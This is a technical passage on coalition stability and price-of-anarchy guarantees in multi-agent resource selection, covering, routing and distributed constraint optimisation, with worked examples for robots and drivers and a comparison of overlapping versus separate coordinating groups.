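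Identical machines avoid the conflict. *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion* (Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya, 2020) proves that one outcome can then be stable at once against single agents, any given set of separate teams and the group of all agents. This holds even if each agent can use only some of the machines, like a robot that can move only to neighbouring cells.

### Groups that must spare their neighbours

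A designer can also restore stability by restricting which moves a group may make. In the *considerate equilibrium* of Hoefer and colleagues, the only groups that may move are cliques in a social network. A clique may move only if at least one member gains and no member or neighbour of a member loses. If all three agents in the two-machine example know one another, agent 1 may no longer join agent 3, because that would make a neighbour worse off. Every arrangement with two agents on one machine and one on the other is then stable.

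Hoefer and colleagues prove that every resource selection game with strictly rising costs has such an outcome, whatever the social network, and that it can be a Nash equilibrium too. Their algorithm finds it by moving one agent at a time:

1. Start from any Nash equilibrium.
2. If an agent on a high machine has more neighbours there than on some low machine, move it to the low machine. Repeat until there is no such agent.
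3. If an agent has equally many neighbours on its high machine and on a low one, check whether the high machine would cost less after losing a user than the low machine costs now. If so, move the agent and return to step 2.
4. When neither step applies, stop.

The proof that this ends uses a *potential function*, a number that falls with every move:

$$\phi(s)=M\sum_i |\mathcal{N}_i(s)|+\sum_r d_r(\ell_r(s)).$$

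Here $\mathcal{N}_i(s)$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours who share its machine, and $d_r(\ell_r(s))$ is the cost of machine $r$ at its current number of users. Step 2 separates neighbours, which lowers the first sum, and $M$ is large enough for this to outweigh any rise in the second. Step 3 leaves the first sum unchanged and lowers the second. Since $\phi$ always falls, the algorithm can't repeat an arrangement, and Hoefer and colleagues show that it stops after polynomially many moves. They also prove that whenever a clique can make a considerate move, step 2 or step 3 applies to one of its members.

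The agent that moves has the same high cost before and after, so agents have no selfish reason to carry out these steps themselves. A designer would have to run the algorithm and assign the machines.

If cliques instead make whatever considerate moves they like, they may never settle, even though a stable outcome exists. Hoefer and colleagues construct an endless sequence of such moves with 266 agents and 95 identical machines, arranged in 19 blocks. Moves within any one block would eventually run out, but some cliques include agents from several blocks. When such a clique moves, one member gains in its own block, which is enough to permit the whole move. Other members swap places in their own blocks without becoming worse off, which returns those blocks to earlier arrangements. Because some blocks go back while others advance, the cycle can repeat forever. If the social network consists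 of separate cliques and the machines are identical, every sequence of moves ends.

### Revisions without end

If no outcome is stable, some permitted group always has a reason to move. In the three-agent example with all pairs permitted, agents 1 and 2 start on the same machine. Agent 1 joins agent 3, then agent 3 joins agent 2, and then agent 2 joins agent 1. After three more such moves, every agent is back where it started. The total cost stays at 5 throughout, so the moves never reduce it.

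Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025), in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, observed the start of such regrouping in a traffic simulation. Fifteen vehicles, ten of them autonomous, have two routes available and all start on the same one. None can save time by switching alone, but because the traffic lights adapt to demand, three autonomous vehicles all arrive sooner if they switch together. Two more then want to join them, but once both have switched, one of the two would rather go back. A human driver may switch after that. These sequences ended in arrangements that no single vehicle wanted to leave. Psarou and colleagues did not check whether new groups might form afterwards, so their simulation doesn't prove that no arrangement is stable.

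The cliques studied by Hoefer and colleagues can cycle even when a stable outcome exists, so endless revision doesn't prove that there is none. In a small system, the designer can find out whether one exists by testing every joint action against every permitted group. Fifteen vehicles choosing between two routes have 32,768 joint actions and 32,767 possible groups, so the check takes about 1.1 billion tests. Each further vehicle roughly quadruples that number.

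This check can be infeasible in larger systems. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, cite earlier work showing that deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete even in symmetric two-player games. They attribute the absence of a strong equilibrium to agents who belong to several groups with incompatible aims. They propose looking instead for the joint behaviour that minimises the largest average gain per member that any group could get by deviating. Such behaviour always exists because this gain need not be zero. They also let agents coordinate through a shared lottery over joint actions, which makes the search more tractable.

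In the three-agent example, any fixed arrangement leaves some pair with an average gain of at least 1/2 per member. Suppose a daily draw decides instead which two agents share and which machine they use. Each pair then has an expected total cost of 10/3. If a pair ignored the draw and always used separate machines, its total cost would be 3, so its average gain is only 1/6 per member. No lottery does better, because the total costs of the three pairs always add up to at least 10, and each pair can reduce its own total to 3. The agents have to decide whether to follow the draw before they learn its result. Otherwise, the two told to share would have the same reason to move as in a fixed arrangement.

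Liu and colleagues show that finding the least tempting behaviour is itself hard in general. Their algorithm is fast only if the graph linking agents who jointly affect someone's payoff is sparse and close to a tree. A resource selection game in which every agent can use every machine is the opposite case, because any two agents can jointly affect a third agent's payoff.

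## Calculating what larger groups guarantee when all agents share one goal

When all agents share a goal, a stable outcome always exists, so the designer can calculate how good the worst one is. This is easiest when every group of up to $k$ agents may coordinate. At $k=1$ each agent decides alone, and at $k=n$ all $n$ agents decide together. Comparing the results from $k=1$ to $k=n$ shows how much each increase in group size improves the worst stable outcome.

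For a single system, the *k-strong price of anarchy* is

$$\text{SPoA}_k=\frac{\min_{a\in S_k}W(a)}{\max_{a}W(a)},$$

where $S_k$ is the set of $k$-strong equilibria. Designers rarely know in advance exactly which rooms, roads or tasks the agents will face, so Ferguson and colleagues take the lowest value over a whole class of problems. If it is 0.6, every stable outcome of every problem in the class has at least 60% of the best possible welfare.

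This guarantee can't fall as $k$ grows, because $S_k$ can only shrink while the best possible welfare stays the same. At $k=n$ the guarantee is 1, because the group of all agents can move to the best joint action from any worse one. Larger groups can matter even more when goals conflict. *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (2025) studies such a case, with $T$ time steps. The best outcome can be infinitely better than a stable one if groups have at most $T-2$ members, but it is at most $T$ times better if groups of $T-1$ may coordinate and prices are ascending.

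### A bound from averaging over groups

To find a guarantee without listing the stable outcomes, we can ask what would happen if different groups switched to their part of the best joint action. Let $a$ be a stable outcome, and choose a group size $z$ no larger than $k$. There are $\binom{n}{z}$ groups of that size. Since $W(a)$ is the same number whichever group we have in mind, it equals its own average over them:

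$$W(a)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{z}}\sum_{|\Gamma|=z}W(a).$$

Now let each group $\Gamma$ in turn switch to its part of $a^{\text{opt}}$ while everyone else stays put. Because $a$ is stable, none of these switches raises welfare:

$$W(a)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\binom{n}{z}}\sum_{|\Gamma|=z}W(a^{\text{opt}}_\Gamma,a_{-\Gamma}).$$

The next step needs a property of the welfare function called *smoothness*. It requires two numbers, $\lambda$ and $\mu$, such that the average on the right is always at least $\lambda W(a^{\text{opt}})-\mu W(a)$. Then

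$$W(a)\ \ge\ \lambda W(a^{\text{opt}})-\mu W(a).$$

Adding $\mu W(a)$ to both sides and dividing gives the bound:

$$\frac{W(a)}{W(a^{\text{opt}})}\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}.$$

The number $\mu$ may be negative as long as $1+\mu$ is positive. Roughgarden used this argument for single agents. Ferguson and colleagues extended it to groups, in a version for costs.

We can check the bound with two robots that cover rooms. With $z=1$, if one robot switches alone to its action in $a^{\text{opt}}$, the two robots together cover at least the rooms that this robot covers in $a^{\text{opt}}$. The welfare values after the two possible switches therefore add up to at least $W(a^{\text{opt}})$, and their average is at least half of it, so $\lambda=1/2$, $\mu=0$ and the guarantee is 1/2. With $z=2$, the only group contains both robots and its switch produces $a^{\text{opt}}$ itself, so $\lambda=1$, $\mu=0$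 and the guarantee is 1. These match the values in the earlier table for two robots and three rooms.

### Covering rooms with any number of robots

The same argument gives an exact formula for covering problems with $n$ robots. Suppose we draw a group of $k$ robots at random and switch it to its part of the best joint action. Any particular robot is in the group with probability $k/n$. If it is, the group leaves out any particular other robot with probability

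$$f=\frac{n-k}{n-1}.$$

This number is 1 when robots decide alone and 0 when they all decide together. The switch affects each room as follows:

- If only the best joint action covers the room, the robots cover it after the switch with probability at least $k/n$, because the group may include a robot that should be there.
- If only the current outcome covers the room, it stays covered with probability at least $1-k/n$.
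- If both cover the room, the robots lose it only when the group includes every robot now in the room and none of those that should be there. This has probability at most $(k/n)f$.

Average welfare after the switch is therefore at least

$$\frac{k}{n}\,W(a^{\text{opt}})+\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}(1+f)\Big)W(a).$$

This is the smoothness inequality with $\lambda=k/n$ and $1+\mu=(k/n)(1+f)$, so the guarantee is

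$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}=\frac{1}{1+f}=\frac{n-1}{2n-k-1}.$$

Filmus and Ward (2012), in *The Power of Local Search*, reached the same ratio by studying an algorithm that chooses a collection of sets to cover as much as it can, swapping up to $k$ of them at a time. They also gave an example showing that the guarantee cannot be higher.

In the paper's example with five robots and groups of up to two, one robot watches four rooms worth 1 each, and the other four robots watch nothing of value. Each of those four could take over one of the rooms, which would free the first robot to watch three new rooms of the same value. The best possible welfare is 7, but no group of one or two robots can raise it above 4 by moving. If the first robot moves to the new rooms and one partner takes over an old room, the system gains three rooms and keeps one of the old four, so welfare is still 4. Three robots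 moving together would reach 5. The ratio of 4/7 matches the formula for $n=5$ and $k=2$.

A sensible starting point doesn't prevent this. Suppose the other four robots each have a room of tiny value to watch, and a planner assigns the robots greedily, always making the choice that adds the most value. The planner first gives the busy robot its four rooms. The other robots would add nothing by watching those rooms too, so the planner gives them their low-value rooms, and the system starts in the trap.

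For 20 robots the formula is $19/(39-k)$:

| Largest group, $k$ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed share of the best coverage | 0.500 | 0.514 | 0.559 | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.950 | 1 |

Ferguson and colleagues calculate the same case by another method and report the same end points, 1/2 and 1. Most of the improvement comes when groups are already large. Going from single robots to pairs adds about 0.014, while going from groups of 19 to the whole fleet adds 0.05.

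The guarantee depends on a group's size relative to the fleet, not its number of robots. Groups of about half the fleet guarantee roughly 2/3 whether there are 20 robots or 2,000. If the group size stays fixed, the guarantee falls towards 1/2 as the fleet grows. With 1,000 robots, letting any two coordinate raises it only from 0.5 to about 0.5003. Pairs may still help a great deal in ordinary cases, but small groups alone can't make the worst case much better in a large fleet.

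### Finding the worst case with a linear program

Covering is simple because a second robot in a room adds nothing. In other problems it adds something: two cameras may see more of a room than one, or two workers may finish a task sooner. Ferguson and colleagues handle all such cases together by writing welfare as

$$W(a)=\sum_r v_r\,w(|a|_r),$$

where $v_r$ is the value of resource $r$, $|a|_r$ is the number of agents using it, and $w$ describes how the benefit depends on that number. For covering, $w$ is 0 with no users and 1 with any positive number.

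Checking stability directly soon becomes impractical. If 20 agents have three actions each and all groups may coordinate, checking just one outcome of one problem takes about 1.1 trillion inequalities, one for each group and each combination of its actions. Ferguson and colleagues instead search all problems in the class at once with a *linear program*, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently because its objective and constraints are linear.

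The first step is to remove every action except each agent's action in the bad equilibrium and its action in the best outcome. The equilibrium is still stable with fewer alternatives, and the best outcome is still available, so the ratio is no better than before. The search for the worst case can therefore skip all problems where agents have more than two actions.

Next, they give each resource a label $(e,x,o)$:

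- $e$ is the number of agents that use it only in the equilibrium;
- $x$ is the number that use it in both outcomes;
- $o$ is the number that use it only in the optimum.

A resource with label $(e,x,o)$ has $e+x$ users in the equilibrium and $x+o$ in the optimum. If a group switches and $\alpha$ of its members leave the resource while $\beta$ join it, the number of users becomes $e+x-\alpha+\beta$. Resources with the same label behave alike on average, so the program needs only the total value for each label, $\theta(e,x,o)$. The three counts add up to between 1 and $n$, so there are 9 labels for two agents, 1,770 for 20, and about $n^3/6$ when $n$ is large.

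Finally, Ferguson and colleagues add up the stability conditions for all groups of the same size, which leaves $k$ conditions. They scale the values so that the equilibrium has welfare 1 and look for the highest possible welfare in the optimum:

$$P^*=\max_{\theta\ge 0}\ \sum_{e,x,o}\theta(e,x,o)\,w(x+o),$$

subject to $\sum\theta(e,x,o)\,w(e+x)=1$ and, for each group size $z$ from 1 to $k$,

$$\sum_{e,x,o}\theta(e,x,o)\Big[\tbinom{n}{z}w(e+x)-\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\tbinom{e}{\alpha}\tbinom{o}{\beta}\tbinom{n-e-o}{z-\alpha-\beta}\,w(e+x-\alpha+\beta)\Big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

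The three binomial coefficients inside the bracket count the groups in which exactly $\alpha$ members leave the resource and $\beta$ join it. The guarantee is $1/P^*$.

When two robots each choose a room to cover on their own, one solution gives a total value of 1 to the label $(1,0,1)$ and 1 to the label $(0,0,1)$. These labels describe the two valuable rooms in the earlier example. Robot 1 watches $r_1$ in the equilibrium, but robot 2 watches it in the optimum. Nobody watches $r_2$ in the equilibrium, but robot 1 does in the optimum. For $z=1$, the bracket is $2-1=1$ for the first label and $0-1=-1$ for the second, so the condition holds with equality. The optimum has welfare 2, and the guarantee is 1/2. Letting the robots coordinate as a pair adds the condition for $z=2$. The brackets are then 0 and $-1$, which rules out this solution, and $P^*$ falls to 1.

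Adding up the stability conditions could have made the bound too pessimistic, because the combined condition can hold even when one particular group could still improve. Ferguson and colleagues rule this out by turning any solution of the program into an actual problem with the same ratio. For each label, they place $n$ resources in a ring and give each agent a position on it. In the equilibrium, an agent uses $e+x$ consecutive resources, starting from its own position. In the optimum, it uses $x+o$ consecutive resources, starting $e$ places further along. They repeat the ring for every possible ordering of the agents. Every group of a given size then faces the same change in welfare, so a condition that holds on average holds for each group.

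With two robots, this construction gives each robot a room worth 1 to watch. Each could instead watch the other's room and a new room, also worth 1. Welfare is 2 and would rise to 4 if both switched. If only one switches, welfare stays at 2, because that robot abandons its own room, duplicates the other robot's work and gains one new room.

### Changing what the groups maximise

So far, every agent and group has maximised welfare itself. A designer can instead give them a different score to maximise and still judge the result by welfare. For example, the two robots from earlier were stuck at a welfare of 1.2, with $r_1$ worth 1.1, $r_2$ worth 1 and $r_3$ worth 0.1. Suppose they maximise a score $U$ that counts a room with two robots at 1.5 times its worth. Robot 2 now joins robot 1 in $r_1$, because this raises $U$ from 1.2 to 1.65. Robot 1 then moves to $r_2$, which raises $U$ to 2.1. Welfare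 falls to 1.1 after the first move but ends at 2.1, the maximum.

Filmus and Ward explain why it helps to give extra weight to a room watched by two robots. Either robot can leave and the room is still watched, so there are more options for the next move. But too much weight makes robots crowd together. Let a room with two robots count $c$ times, with $c$ between 1 and 2. Two examples show what goes wrong when $c$ is too low and when it is too high.

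In the first, each robot watches a room worth 1 and could instead watch the other's room plus a new room worth $2-c$. If only one robot switches, $U$ stays at 2, so neither does, and welfare stays at 2. If both switched, it would be $6-2c$. The ratio is $1/(3-c)$, which is low if $c$ is small. In the second, both robots watch the same room worth 1, and one of them could move to an empty room worth $c-1$. Moving would leave $U$ at $c$, so the robot stays, and welfare is 1 when it could be $c$. The ratio is $1/c$, which is low if $c$ is large. The best compromise is $c=3/2$, where both ratios are 2/3. No other weight gives a better guarantee for two robots that decide alone, and plain welfare guarantees them only 1/2.

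For $n$ agents deciding alone, Ferguson and colleagues report from earlier work that the best objective guarantees a share of $1-1/E_n$, where

$$E_n=\Big(\frac{1}{0!}+\frac{1}{1!}+\dots+\frac{1}{(n-1)!}\Big)+\frac{1}{(n-1)\cdot(n-1)!}.$$

The guarantee is 2/3 for two agents and about 0.632 for 20. With 20 robots, Filmus and Ward's weights make a room with two robots count about 1.42 times as much as a room with one, and a room with three about 1.67 times as much as a room with one. Under plain welfare, 20 robots need groups of nine to reach a similar guarantee of 19/30, or about 0.633. Changing the objective is therefore a strong alternative to adding links, at least in the worst case.

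The two measures don't automatically work together, because an objective that suits single agents may not suit groups. Suppose robot 1 can only watch a room worth 1, and robot 2 can join it or watch a room worth 0.4. With $c=3/2$, joining gives a score of 1.5 and separating gives 1.4, so the robots choose the same room even when they decide as a pair. The pair would separate if it maximised welfare, but then the robots would no longer share one goal. Robot 2, deciding alone by its own score, would return to robot 1's room, the pair would separate again, and this would repeat forever.

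Ferguson and colleagues also give a second linear program, which allows a different objective for each group size. Its solution is an upper limit on the guarantee that any redesign could achieve. They conjecture that a single objective for all sizes can reach this limit. For the group of all agents, the best objective is welfare itself, which gives a guarantee of 1.

Filmus and Ward cite Feige's proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than $1-1/e$ of the best coverage, again about 0.632, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Larger groups can exceed that figure only because finding a large group's best response can be a hard problem.

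### Drivers who all minimise total delay

Deciding alone can also lengthen delays on the roads, where the total delay can reach 3 times the minimum even if every driver tries to minimise it, compared with 2.5 times if drivers are selfish. Both figures hold for *affine* delays, meaning that the delay on each road is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the number of drivers using it.

A small example reaches the figure of 3. Two drivers each have their own street, where the delay in minutes equals the number of users, and each takes a private 2-minute detour to reach it. Each driver could instead use the other's street without a detour.

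| Who switches | Driver 1's delay | Driver 2's delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Driver 1 only | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An altruistic driver has no reason to switch alone, because the minute it saves is a minute the other driver loses. A selfish driver switches to save that minute. The other driver then switches too, cutting its own delay from 4 minutes to 1, and the total falls to 2. Selfish drivers avoid getting stuck here because they ignore the harm they cause at first, but they can get stuck in other inefficient arrangements, which is why their figure is 2.5. Two altruistic drivers who can coordinate switch together.

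When drivers decide in groups, the ratio can fall below the roughly 2.012 that Ferguson and colleagues give for the best objective when drivers decide alone. For costs, the smoothness argument works with the inequalities reversed. The average cost after the switch must be at most $\lambda C(s^{\text{opt}})-\mu C(s)$, where $C$ is the total delay, $s$ is the stable outcome and $s^{\text{opt}}$ is the best one. The ratio is then at most $\lambda/(1+\mu)$. With affine delays, this holds for $\lambda=(k/n)(1+2f)$ and $1+\mu=k/n$, where $f$ is again the chance that a group containing one driver leaves out a particular other driver.

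To confirm these values, take a road whose delay equals its number of users, with $a$ drivers on it only in the equilibrium and $b$ only in the optimum. The inequality for this road reduces to

$$f\,\big[(a-b)(a-b-1)+2b(b-1)\big]\ \ge\ 0,$$

which is true because the product of two consecutive whole numbers is never negative. Drivers who use the road in both outcomes only make the inequality easier to satisfy, and fixed delays satisfy it too. So if any $k$ altruistic drivers may coordinate, total delay is at most

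$$1+2f=3-\frac{2(k-1)}{n-1}$$

times the minimum. The ratio falls in equal steps from 3 to 1 as $k$ rises from 1 to $n$.

The formula is exact. For three drivers and groups of up to two, it gives 2, and a version of the last example reaches that figure. The drivers are arranged in a circle, and each has its own street and a detour of 1 minute. Each could use the next driver's street instead. Their total time is 6 minutes, but it could be 3. One driver switching alone raises the total to 7, and two switching together leave it at 6, so the total falls only if all three switch together.

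With 20 drivers, altruism has a better guarantee than selfishness once groups of six may coordinate, which lowers the ratio to about 2.47. With groups of eleven, the ratio falls to about 1.95, which is better than any objective can guarantee when drivers decide alone. In larger systems, the group sizes needed for these two improvements are about a quarter and about half of all drivers. For steeper delays, Ferguson and colleagues use linear programs like the one for welfare. Their upper and lower bounds match in all four families of delay they calculated, and the guarantee improves as groups grow.

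### Lists that leave some groups out

All these formulas assume that *every* group of up to $k$ agents may coordinate. The averages run over all such groups, so if the designer leaves some out, the stability condition no longer applies to every term. A communication network with few links leaves out most of these groups.

The formula gives 4/7 for five robots when any two may coordinate. But if only neighbours on a line may do so, robots 0 and 2 never decide together. If these two are in the original trap and the other robots have nothing useful to do, welfare is stuck at 1 when it could be 2, so the guarantee is only 1/2. Larger groups don't help as long as some two robots never belong to the same one. For example, if {0, 1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 4} may coordinate, robots 0 and 4 can be in the trap, and the guarantee for covering problems in general is still 1/2. By the same reasoning, the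 ratio for altruistic drivers stays at 3.

A designer can do better by taking into account which agents affect each other. Two robots at opposite ends of a building may never be able to watch the same room, so it doesn't matter that they can't plan together. *Quality Guarantees on k-Optimal Solutions for Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Pearce and Tambe) gave the first guarantees for this kind of problem, in which welfare is a sum of rewards that each depend on a few agents. It assumed groups of up to $k$ agents. *Quality guarantees for region optimal DCOP algorithms* (Vinyals, Shieh and colleagues, 2011) extended the result to any collection of groups, provided that no reward is negative.

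Their quick version of the bound is another smoothness argument. Let each permitted group in turn switch to its part of the best joint action. A reward that depends only on the group's members rises or falls to its value in the optimum. A reward that depends on none of them stays as it is. A reward that depends on some members and some outsiders could become anything, so the proof counts it as zero. Let $c$ be the smallest number of permitted groups that contain all the agents behind any one reward, and let $d$ be the smallest number that contain none of them. Averaging over the $|\mathcal{C}|$ groups gives $\lambda=c/|\mathcal{C}|$ and $\mu=-d/|\mathcal{C}|$, so the guarantee is

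$$\frac{c}{|\mathcal{C}|-d}.$$

Vinyals and colleagues apply this to six agents in a ring, where each reward depends on two neighbouring agents. If each agent can coordinate with its immediate neighbours, there are six groups of three. For each reward, two groups contain both of its agents and two contain neither, so the guarantee is $2/(6-2)=1/2$. If each agent can also coordinate with agents two steps away, four of the six groups contain both agents and none contain neither, so the guarantee is 4/6, or 2/3. Earlier bounds that did not depend on the network's shape were only 1/3 and 1/2 for these two cases.

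Adding a group can lower the quick bound, even though it can't lower the true guarantee. In the example of five robots on a line, if each reward depends on two neighbours and the four linked pairs may coordinate, the bound is $1/(4-1)=1/3$. Using the three trios {0, 1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} instead also gives 1/3, but leaving the middle trio out of the calculation raises the bound to 1/2. This higher value is valid for all three trios, since an outcome that is stable against three groups is stable against any two of them. A designer can therefore calculate the bound for several subsets of the permitted groups and keep the highest result.

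Vinyals and colleagues also give a linear program that finds the exact guarantee for a given network and list by treating the rewards as unknowns. The program grows quickly with the size of the largest group. Solving it for the five robots confirms the guarantees of 1/3 for the linked pairs and 1/2 for the trios.

These guarantees can be much lower than those for covering because they don't assume diminishing returns. If every two agents share a reward and every group of $k$ may coordinate, the quick bound is

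$$\frac{k-1}{2n-k-1}.$$

For 20 agents, the guarantee is 0 at $k=1$, 1/37 at $k=2$ and 9/29 (about 0.31) at $k=10$. It is 0 at $k=1$ because agents who change actions one at a time can get stuck with nothing, as in Nash's example, where two players earn 1 only if both pick their first action. In covering problems, each robot's contribution shrinks as others join in, so a robot can always secure some value by itself. A designer should therefore check whether agents mostly duplicate or complement each other's work before relying on the 1/2 guarantee.

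Recent work on arbitrary networks usually assumes diminishing returns (*submodularity*), but it uses links differently. In *Distributed Online Submodular Maximization under Communication Delays* (2026), agents choose their actions simultaneously and use their links to exchange information. The guarantee includes a term for each agent's "centralization of information", which measures the performance lost because that agent doesn't hear from everyone. It covers every network, from one with no links to one with a link between every two agents. In *Self-Configurable Mesh-Networks for Scalable Distributed Submodular Bandit Optimization* (2026), agents choose their links as well as their actions. In the target-tracking simulations of *Optimistic Distributed Submodular Coordination with Applications to Multi-Target Tracking with Multiple Robots* (2026), robots gained little from having more than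 about ten neighbours.

Agents can share information without being allowed to act together. In the original trap, each robot could know exactly what the other is doing and still be unable to raise welfare by changing only its own behavior.

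## Choosing between overlapping and separate groups

A designer who cannot let every group of a given size coordinate has to choose a smaller set of groups and decide whether an agent may belong to more than one. For example, twenty robots could work in ten fixed pairs, or each robot could plan with its left neighbour at one moment and its right neighbour at the next. If all agents share one goal and every separate team fits inside one of the overlapping groups, the overlapping groups guarantee at least as much as the separate teams. But separate teams usually need less calculation and never give one agent two conflicting plans.

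### The inclusion rule

Let $S(\mathcal{C})$ be the set of joint actions that are stable when the groups in $\mathcal{C}$ may coordinate. If the designer adds groups to make a longer list $\mathcal{C}'$, then

$$S(\mathcal{C}')\subseteq S(\mathcal{C}).$$

To prove this, take any joint action $a$ in $S(\mathcal{C}')$. No group in $\mathcal{C}'$ can raise welfare by changing its own part of $a$. Every group in $\mathcal{C}$ is also in $\mathcal{C}'$, so no group in $\mathcal{C}$ can raise welfare either, and $a$ is in $S(\mathcal{C})$. Adding groups can therefore remove stable outcomes but never create them. The best joint action $a^{\text{opt}}$ is stable for both lists, so neither set is empty, and

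$$\frac{\min_{a\in S(\mathcal{C}')}W(a)}{W(a^{\text{opt}})}\ \ge\ \frac{\min_{a\in S(\mathcal{C})}W(a)}{W(a^{\text{opt}})}.$$

The proof also works if each group in $\mathcal{C}$ is contained in some group in $\mathcal{C}'$, because subgroups are redundant when all agents share a goal. The overlapping pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} therefore guarantee at least as much as either the team {1, 2} with agent 3 alone or the team {2, 3} with agent 1 alone.

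We can't use the rule to compare these overlapping pairs with the team {1, 3} and agent 2 alone, because neither pair contains both 1 and 3. If agents 1 and 3 are the robots in the original room-covering trap and agent 2 has nothing useful to do, the team {1, 3} can escape but the overlapping pairs can't. Separate groups that match how the agents affect each other can therefore achieve more than overlapping groups that don't.

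The rule also depends on the shared goal, since an extra pair can remove every stable outcome when agents have their own costs.

### Three agents and three actions

In this example, three agents each choose A, B or C, and CCA means that agents 1 and 2 choose C while agent 3 chooses A. Welfare is 10 at CCC, 8 at CCA and BCC, 6 at AAA, 5 at BBB, and 0 at the other 22 joint actions.

| Permitted groups | Stable outcomes | Worst stable welfare | Guarantee |
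|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | CCC, AAA, BBB, ABC, ACB, CAB | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2}, {3} | CCC, BBB | 5 | 0.5 |
| {2, 3}, {1} | CCC, AAA | 6 | 0.6 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | CCC, AAA, BBB | 5 | 0.5 |
| {1, 2}, {2, 3} | CCC | 10 | 1 |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3} | CCC, BBB | 5 | 0.5 |
| {1, 3}, {2, 3} | CCC, AAA | 6 | 0.6 |

Agents who decide alone can get stuck at an outcome worth 0, such as ABC, where any change by one agent leads to another outcome worth 0. All three partitions prevent this, but each leaves at least one poor outcome stable. With the team {1, 2}, the agents can leave AAA because the team can move to CCA and agent 3 can then switch to C. They can't leave BBB because every change by the team or by agent 3 lowers welfare to 0. With the team {2, 3}, they can leave BBB through BCC, but they can't leave AAA.

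If the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} may both coordinate, the agents can leave AAA and BBB, and only CCC is stable. From AAA, agents 1 and 2 move to C together, which makes C the best action for agent 3 as well. Agents 2 and 3 have no reason to move first, since ACC is worth 0. From BBB, agents 2 and 3 move to C first, and agent 1 follows. A partition gives agent 2 at most one partner, so it blocks at least one of these routes.

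Ferguson and colleagues chose not to divide agents into separate groups because overlap helps connect decisions in different parts of a system, even if only indirectly. In their paper on congestion, they add that agents in several groups can produce "cascading effects of collaboration". They don't measure how much of the benefit comes from overlap, because their bounds apply to lists that contain every group up to a given size.

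### When overlap adds nothing

The benefit depends on which agent the groups share. If the two pairs share agent 1 instead of agent 2, BBB remains stable, and if they share agent 3, AAA remains stable. In both cases, the guarantee is no higher than if one of the pairs coordinated and the remaining agent acted alone.

Research on distributed constraint optimisation, in which agents try to maximise a sum of local rewards, has compared rules for forming overlapping groups. *Asynchronous Algorithms for Approximate Distributed Constraint Optimization* reports that groups based on distance consistently reached better solutions in the long run than groups based on size, but that the results on speed were mixed. Vinyals and colleagues propose a rule that combines distance with a limit on size, and report that it outperforms both of the other rules.

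For a change to spread, each step must also raise welfare. Suppose CCA and BCC are worth 4 instead of 8. Then no pair will leave AAA or BBB, because those halfway outcomes are worse than staying put. The guarantee for the overlapping pairs falls from 1 to 0.5, and permitting all three pairs doesn't raise it. Only all three agents acting together can move directly to CCC.

Probine, Low and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*, show a similar limit for robots that plan over time. In one example, two agents each choose a number at three time steps, $x_1,x_2,x_3$ and $y_1,y_2,y_3$, and both want to minimise

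$$\sum_t x_t^2+\sum_t y_t^2-\frac45\Big(\sum_t x_t\Big)\Big(\sum_t y_t\Big).$$

If every number is 0, the cost is 0, and the agents cannot lower it by jointly changing their numbers at any two time steps. For example, changing all four of those numbers to 1 raises the cost to $4-3.2=0.8$. But changing all six numbers to 1 lowers the cost to $6-7.2=-1.2$. Planning all three time steps together can therefore achieve a lower cost than planning every pair together, even though the pairs overlap. Similarly, a chain of overlapping groups may be much weaker than one large group.

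### More coordination can make one run worse

The inclusion rule compares the worst stable outcomes. It doesn't promise that a particular run will end higher when more groups may coordinate.

Suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1. Welfare is 1 at 000, 2 at 100, 8 at 110, 10 at 101 and 0 elsewhere. The agents start at 000 and move alone in the order 1, 3, 2. Agent 1 moves to 1, which raises welfare to 2. Agent 3 then moves to 1, which raises it to 10, and agent 2 stays at 0.

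Now suppose the pair {1, 2} may coordinate too and moves first. Its best response is 110, worth 8. Neither the pair nor any single agent can improve on this, so the run ends there instead of reaching 101, which is worth 10.

The guarantee nevertheless rises from 0 to 0.8. Agents who decide alone can get stuck at 011, which is worth 0, but the pair {1, 2} can move from there to 101. The lower result is also partly due to the order of moves, since single agents moving in the order 1, 2, 3 would also end at 8.

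Adding the pair can raise or lower average final welfare, depending on where runs start. If the next group to move is drawn at random from the permitted groups, adding the pair lowers the average from 9 to about 8.3 for runs that start at 000, but raises it from about 7.9 to 9.0 when all eight starting points are equally likely. A designer who knows where runs usually begin should therefore simulate those runs as well as calculate the guarantee.

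If agents 2 and 3 may also coordinate, the group no longer gets stuck at 110, because that pair can move it to 101. With both overlapping pairs allowed, 101 is the only stable outcome. To move from 110 to 101, agent 2, which belongs to both pairs, has to undo its earlier move and switch back to 0 as agent 3 switches to 1.

Ferguson and colleagues simulated 25 agents choosing among sets of 100 resources. In each of 100 runs, they tried randomly drawn groups of one to five agents. Larger groups had higher average welfare, both during the runs and in the long term. This is evidence about group size more than overlap, because the simulation did not include fixed, separate teams.

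### The case for separate teams

**Fewer evaluations.** A group of $k$ agents with $m$ actions each has $m^k$ combinations to compare. If every group of $k$ takes a turn, Ferguson and colleagues count

$$\binom{n}{k}m^k$$

welfare evaluations per round. For 20 agents with three actions each, letting all 190 pairs take a turn requires 1,710 evaluations. Ten separate pairs require only 90. But a designer who wants some overlap doesn't have to permit every pair, and the 19 neighbouring pairs on a line require 171 evaluations.

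**Simultaneous decisions.** If overlapping groups decide at the same time, they may choose different actions for the agent they share. In the example with actions A, B and C, suppose the agents are at ABC. The pair {1, 2} plans to move to CCC and expects a welfare of 10, while the pair {2, 3} plans to move to AAA and expects 6. If agents 1 and 3 carry out their plans and agent 2 follows the second pair, the result is CAA, which has a welfare of 0.

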